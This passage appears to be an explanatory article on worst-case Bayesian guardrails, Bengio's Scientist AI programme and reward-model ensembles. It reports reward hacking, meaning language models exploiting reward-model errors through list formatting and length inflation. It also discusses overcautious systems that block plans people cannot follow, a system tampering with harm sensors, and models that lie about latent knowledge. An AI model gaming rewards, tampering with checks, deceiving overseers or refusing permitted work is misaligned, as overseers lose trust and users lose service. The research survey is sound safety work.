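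2. To find the average of this factor, multiply it by the true probability of each possible observation and add up the results. The true probabilities cancel, which leaves a sum of the average's own probabilities. That sum is at most 1, so W never rises on average.
3. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. W starts at 1/P. Setting k to 1/d shows that W has at most a probability d of ever reaching 1/(dP).

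For example, suppose the true hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and an equally weighted rival gives heads a probability of 0.9. W starts at 2. Heads would raise it to 2.8 and tails would lower it to 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average of W after one toss is still 2.

If P is 0.01 and d is 0.05, the true hypothesis keeps a weight of at least 0.0005, or 1/2,000, with 95% probability. A system that tracks every hypothesis above this weight never has to track more than 2,000 at once, because the weights add up to 1. As long as the true hypothesis is among them,

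true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm that any tracked hypothesis predicts

In the opening example, this limit is 0.9. The paper proves the same limit for a slightly larger set of hypotheses. An ordinary ensemble of five would almost certainly miss a hypothesis with a weight of 1/2,000.

Stronger guarantees require tracking many more hypotheses. Lowering the probability of failure to one in a million reduces the cut-off to one in 100 million. The system's designers also have to guess P, the true hypothesis's prior weight, because they don't know which hypothesis is true. If P is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, they need a cut-off of one in 200,000 to keep the 95% guarantee.

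### When the bound is vacuous

The paper also gives a weaker bound that doesn't require a list of hypotheses. The true hypothesis's posterior weight is at least dP, so its harm prediction is at most that weight times the prediction, divided by dP. The true hypothesis is one of the candidates, so this is at most

largest value of (posterior weight × predicted harm) / (d × P)

In the opening example, the products are 0.006, 0.006 and 0.09. Dividing the largest by 0.0005 gives a limit of 180, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only if every product is below 0.0005, so a hypothesis with a weight of 0.6 would have to predict a harm probability below about 0.0008.

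The stronger bound is vacuous only if a tracked hypothesis predicts certain harm. But it may then block an action because of a hypothesis with a weight of just over 1/2,000.

If the observations are independent and come from one fixed source, no cut-off is necessary. Once there are enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior weight. The hypothesis with the largest product of weight and predicted harm then predicts at least as much harm as the true one, because its weight is no higher and its product is at least as large. But nobody can tell when there are enough data, and the proof requires the hypotheses to make different predictions about the observations. The animal rule and the background rule make the same predictions about photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, so the proof does not apply to them. The bound with the cut-off still holds in that case.

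### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The average payout from each lever depended on ten hidden yes-or-no settings, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. An agent could make up to 25 pulls, but high rewards were dangerous because a payout above a certain size made the machine explode and ended the game.

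A guardrail is a check that blocks an action if its estimated risk is too high. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each of several guardrails. With a very low cut-off, the worst-case guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but kept the reward low. With a cut-off close to 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. With cut-offs in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail based on the average. The average-based guardrail prevented all explosions when the limit on risk was strict, but not when it was looser.

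A guardrail that permitted a 10% risk of explosion per action allowed many explosions even when it used the true probabilities, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one. The risk limit for each action therefore has to depend on how many actions the system will take.

### Would a cautious system ever act?

Some AI safety researchers object that a worst-case rule would block almost everything. One candidate hypothesis, for example, is that harm occurs whenever people would not understand what is going on. If people can label only situations they understand, this hypothesis fits their labels as well as the true one does. With a prior weight of, say, 0.01 each, the two hypotheses keep equal posterior weights, so any cut-off that excludes the unwanted one also excludes the true one. A system that keeps both blocks every plan too complicated for people to follow.

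Evidence of harmless outcomes in cases people had not understood could remove the unwanted hypothesis. Suppose this hypothesis gives such an outcome a probability of 0.1 and the true hypothesis gives it 0.99. The unwanted hypothesis would have about 1/98 of the true one's weight after two such cases and about 1/9,600 after four, which is below the earlier cut-off of 1/2,000. But people would have to establish that no harm had occurred, which is hardest when they don't understand the situation. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, and they list excessive caution as an open problem.

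Defenders add that an overcautious system could still help design better technology, including safer AI systems, even if it would be a poor choice for landing a burning aircraft. Critics reply that refusing to act can also cause harm, and a rule that checks only proposed actions ignores this. Developers whose system never acts would also be tempted to loosen the limit until it does.

### The truth may be missing, and harm is hard to define

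If the true hypothesis has no prior weight, the bound gives no guarantee. Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, but the only hypotheses are that heads has a probability of 0.7 or 0.3. Ten more heads than tails favours 0.7 by nearly 5,000 to 1. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least ten about 37% of the time, so the posterior can put almost all its weight on a false hypothesis, and it keeps swinging between the two forever.

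With independent data, the posterior usually settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth. But a hypothesis may be closest because it predicts everyday events well, and still be wrong about a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues would like bounds that need only partial explanations, because any set of candidates is unlikely to include a complete and correct model of the world.

Their mathematics also assumes that each hypothesis can give a probability of harm, so someone has to specify what harm means. One option is to include hypotheses that interpret harm differently and be cautious about all of them. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm happens and another predicts when sensors *record* harm. While the sensors work, both fit the data equally well, so a low enough cut-off keeps both. If the first hypothesis also counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the system can avoid even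 a first attempt at tampering.

Critics doubt that this makes the problem much easier. A list with every conceivable definition of harm would rule out every action, and choosing a shorter list that still includes the right one may be as hard as defining harm directly. They also ask how anyone could distinguish a system that correctly reports an unfamiliar plan as safe from one that is confidently wrong or lying. AI safety researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

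### How far had the programme got by 2026?

Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a safe system doesn't require a complete solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). He proposes marking verified facts in the training data differently from things people merely claimed. Users could then ask the system whether something is true, rather than what a person would say about it. He thinks such a system might withhold what it knows but would not lie.

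Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop these ideas. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026 his team published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a formal safety case for what they call Scientist AI. LawZero summarises the argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Training rewards the system for the explanatory power of its hypotheses and never for the consequences of its answers, so it has no incentive to manipulate people. To cause serious harm, it would have to coordinate dishonesty across many separate answers. Under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a system that does this. Separate code handles any actions, and a guardrail withholds answers it rates as too risky.

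The 2024 bounds protect against choosing the wrong hypothesis. The 2026 argument mainly addresses the danger that the predictor itself might acquire goals. That argument is mathematical, and a working system would still have to meet its conditions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training an honest system requires changing only the training objective and how the data are processed. Critics question whether the approach will work as well in practice, and whether it can catch up with the leading AI models in time to matter. In November 2026, Be Giant described the system as still being built.

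### Reward models: a practical test

Researchers have tested averaging and caution most thoroughly on reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Developers either train the language model to earn high scores or have it write many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

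Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models at a time and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the multiple is 0.5 and five models score three answers as follows.

| Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer: 5, 5, 6, 5, 4 | 5.0 | 4 | 4.8 |
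| Answer that fools one model: 12, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 5.4 | 3 | −0.1 |
| Answer that fools all five: 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

The answer that one model scores too highly ranks above the sound answer under the mean, but not under the two cautious rules. The answer that all five models score too highly ranks first under all three rules.

Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model to stand in for people's true preferences, and in some experiments they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% without mislabelled data and 75% with it. With mislabelled data, the true score eventually fell as the number of answers grew if they chose by the ensemble's mean score, but not if they used the cautious rules.

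When they trained the language model on the scores instead, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Combining the rules with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and it noticeably reduced performance.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained reward models on real human preferences and compared two kinds of ensemble. In one, the members shared a pretrained model and differed only in their later training. In the other, each member was pretrained separately with a different random seed. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models with different pretraining chose different best answers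 from the same 16 more than half the time.

Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked best. In a summarisation test, the researchers measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Taking the mean of the members' scores usually worked about as well as the more cautious rules, and taking the minimum worked worse overall.

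Even the best ensembles shared some errors. After the model was trained for helpfulness, it formatted about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made the model write shorter summaries that left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. The researchers suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

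### One formula from the average to the worst case

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that Coste and colleagues' three rules are limits or approximations of a single formula:

cautious reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−reward/β))

One can imagine an adversary who shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict low rewards, but faces a penalty, scaled by β, that grows as the weights move further from their original values. A very large β gives the ordinary average, and a β close to zero gives the worst case.

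The formula also works for the opening example if the reward is minus the predicted harm. Changing the sign of the result then gives the risk.

| β | Risk used | Approximation from mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 1 | 0.147 | 0.137 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 3.6 |

A user can therefore choose a level of caution anywhere between 0.102 and 0.9. The last column gives the mean plus the variance divided by 2β, which is exact only if the predictions are normally distributed. For small β, this estimate can be more pessimistic than every candidate's prediction, and here it exceeds 1. A small ensemble also estimates the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

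Caution is an extra assumption that the user has to justify. Hahami and colleagues also use a standard Bayesian treatment of rewards to derive a formula with the opposite signs, under which uncertainty makes an answer *more* attractive.

### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no method can detect shared errors from the members' scores alone. If five judges all score an answer 9, its true quality may be 9, or it may be 3 with a shared error of 6.

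Suppose each of J judges makes an error that all share, with variance S, and an independent error of its own, with variance U. Then

variance of the average judge's error = S + U/J

expected disagreement = U × (J − 1)/J

With five judges and U = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8 whatever the value of S. But the variance of the error in their average is 0.2 if S is 0 and 1.2 if S is 1. Adding judges reduces only the part of this variance that comes from U. In one of the paper's tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

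Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and each method chose one answer per problem.

| Method | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Minimum of five | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Perfect choice | 36.7% |

The five judges together chose 2.8 percentage points more correct answers than a single judge did on average. The differences between the mean and the rules that were cautious about disagreement are too small to distinguish from chance, and the caution did nothing to close the large gap to a perfect choice. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

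*Helping or Herding?* recommended measuring how far an answer lies from the training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing the best of several answers, giving each a caution score as well as a reward. In its case studies, the caution score flagged answers that had earned high rewards through spurious correlations.

Finding errors that all the judges share requires an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks the answer. Afrin and Shihab prove that two such measures with independent errors are enough to estimate the judges' shared error. When they compared two other reward models as possible outside measures, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions. On the mathematics problems, they also used exact answer-checking as one of the two measures. The resulting limit on the error was valid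 but too loose to be useful, because they had 80 pairs of answers and needed about 100,000.
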